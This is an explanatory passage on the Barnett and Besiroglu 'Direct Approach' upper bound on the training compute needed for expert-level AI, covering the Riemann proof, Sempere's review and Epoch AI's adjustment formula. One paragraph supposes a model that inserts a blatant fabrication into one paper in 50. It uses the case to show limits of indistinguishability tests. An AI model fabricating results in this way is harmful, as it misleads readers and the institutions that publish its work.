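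Barnett and Besiroglu never claimed that a competent model must be hard to recognise, so none of this contradicts them. The Riemann proof is consistent with their estimate being an upper bound, but it suggests that the bound is loose, since models reached expert performance on some tasks long before they could pass as experts.

### Whether competence is enough to replace the expert

Many mathematicians think a correct proof is only part of what they should produce. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". It also cites Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to focus less on producing proofs and more on explaining, checking and improving them. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight.

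These objections apply to a model that solves problems without resembling a mathematician. They are much weaker against a model that nobody could distinguish from a mathematician, because it would have to explain its proofs as well as a mathematician does, and an unreadable proof would reveal that it was a model. Being indistinguishable therefore takes more than solving the problem, and some of the extra compute in the bound goes toward other things that experts do.

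Reliability is harder to guarantee. Suppose a model writes exactly like a good scientist, except that one paper in 50 contains a blatant fabrication that no good scientist would commit. On average, a judge would have to read about 45 of its papers to become 90% confident that a machine had written them. The model would easily pass a one-paper test, but an institute that used it to write 500 papers a year would publish about ten fabrications.

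In his 2023 review of the method, Sempere states a stricter condition, that it should take multiple papers to tell the model from a talented scientist. This would catch more faults, but requiring three papers instead of one would raise the bound on compute more than a thousandfold.

Institutions may also refuse to let AI replace human writers, however capable it is. For its 2026 position papers, NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write substantially all of the text themselves and limited AI to tasks such as copy-editing. The organisers called AI text "often slick" but warned that it could stray from what the authors meant.

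### How loose the bound might be

Sempere called the Direct Approach elegant and recommended publication, though he thought it might not be enough for a forecast on its own. He wanted the paper to state more prominently that its estimate is an upper bound, and to list every assumption behind it, perhaps in a chart. He expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling laws would keep holding. He also worried that a formula with so many adjustable constants could be made to fit almost anything, though he had no strong view on whether this one had been.

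To adjust its forecasting model for looseness, Epoch AI took each compute requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, and multiplied that distance by 5/7:

log₁₀(adjusted compute) = 25 + (5/7) × (log₁₀(compute) − 25)

The adjustment lowers the estimate for a scientific paper at S = 53 from 2 × 10^31 FLOP to about 3 × 10^29, a factor of about 60. It lowers the estimate based on Russell's experts from 4 × 10^32 FLOP to 3 × 10^30, a factor of about 150. Larger requirements shrink more, so the adjustment assumes that the bound is looser for longer or harder tasks. Both reductions fit Epoch's view that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high.

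The achievements of 2026 may justify a larger adjustment. Suppose a model could do the work of a scientific paper after 10^28 FLOP of training, over ten times the highest estimate for GPT-4.5. The original bound would then be about 2,000 times too high and the adjusted one about 30 times too high. This is only an illustration, and proving a theorem that a computer can check is different from doing experimental science. The bound also counts only training compute. Yamada and colleagues found that the AI Scientist wrote better papers when it was given more compute for each one, so some of the competence comes from compute that the bound leaves out.

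Barnett and Besiroglu suggested measuring the looseness directly by using their method to calculate the compute needed for human-level play at tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then comparing the results with the compute developers historically needed to master each game. The ratio would show how much more compute it takes to play like a person than to play as well as one. That ratio might be very different for science, where experts must also explain what they have found.
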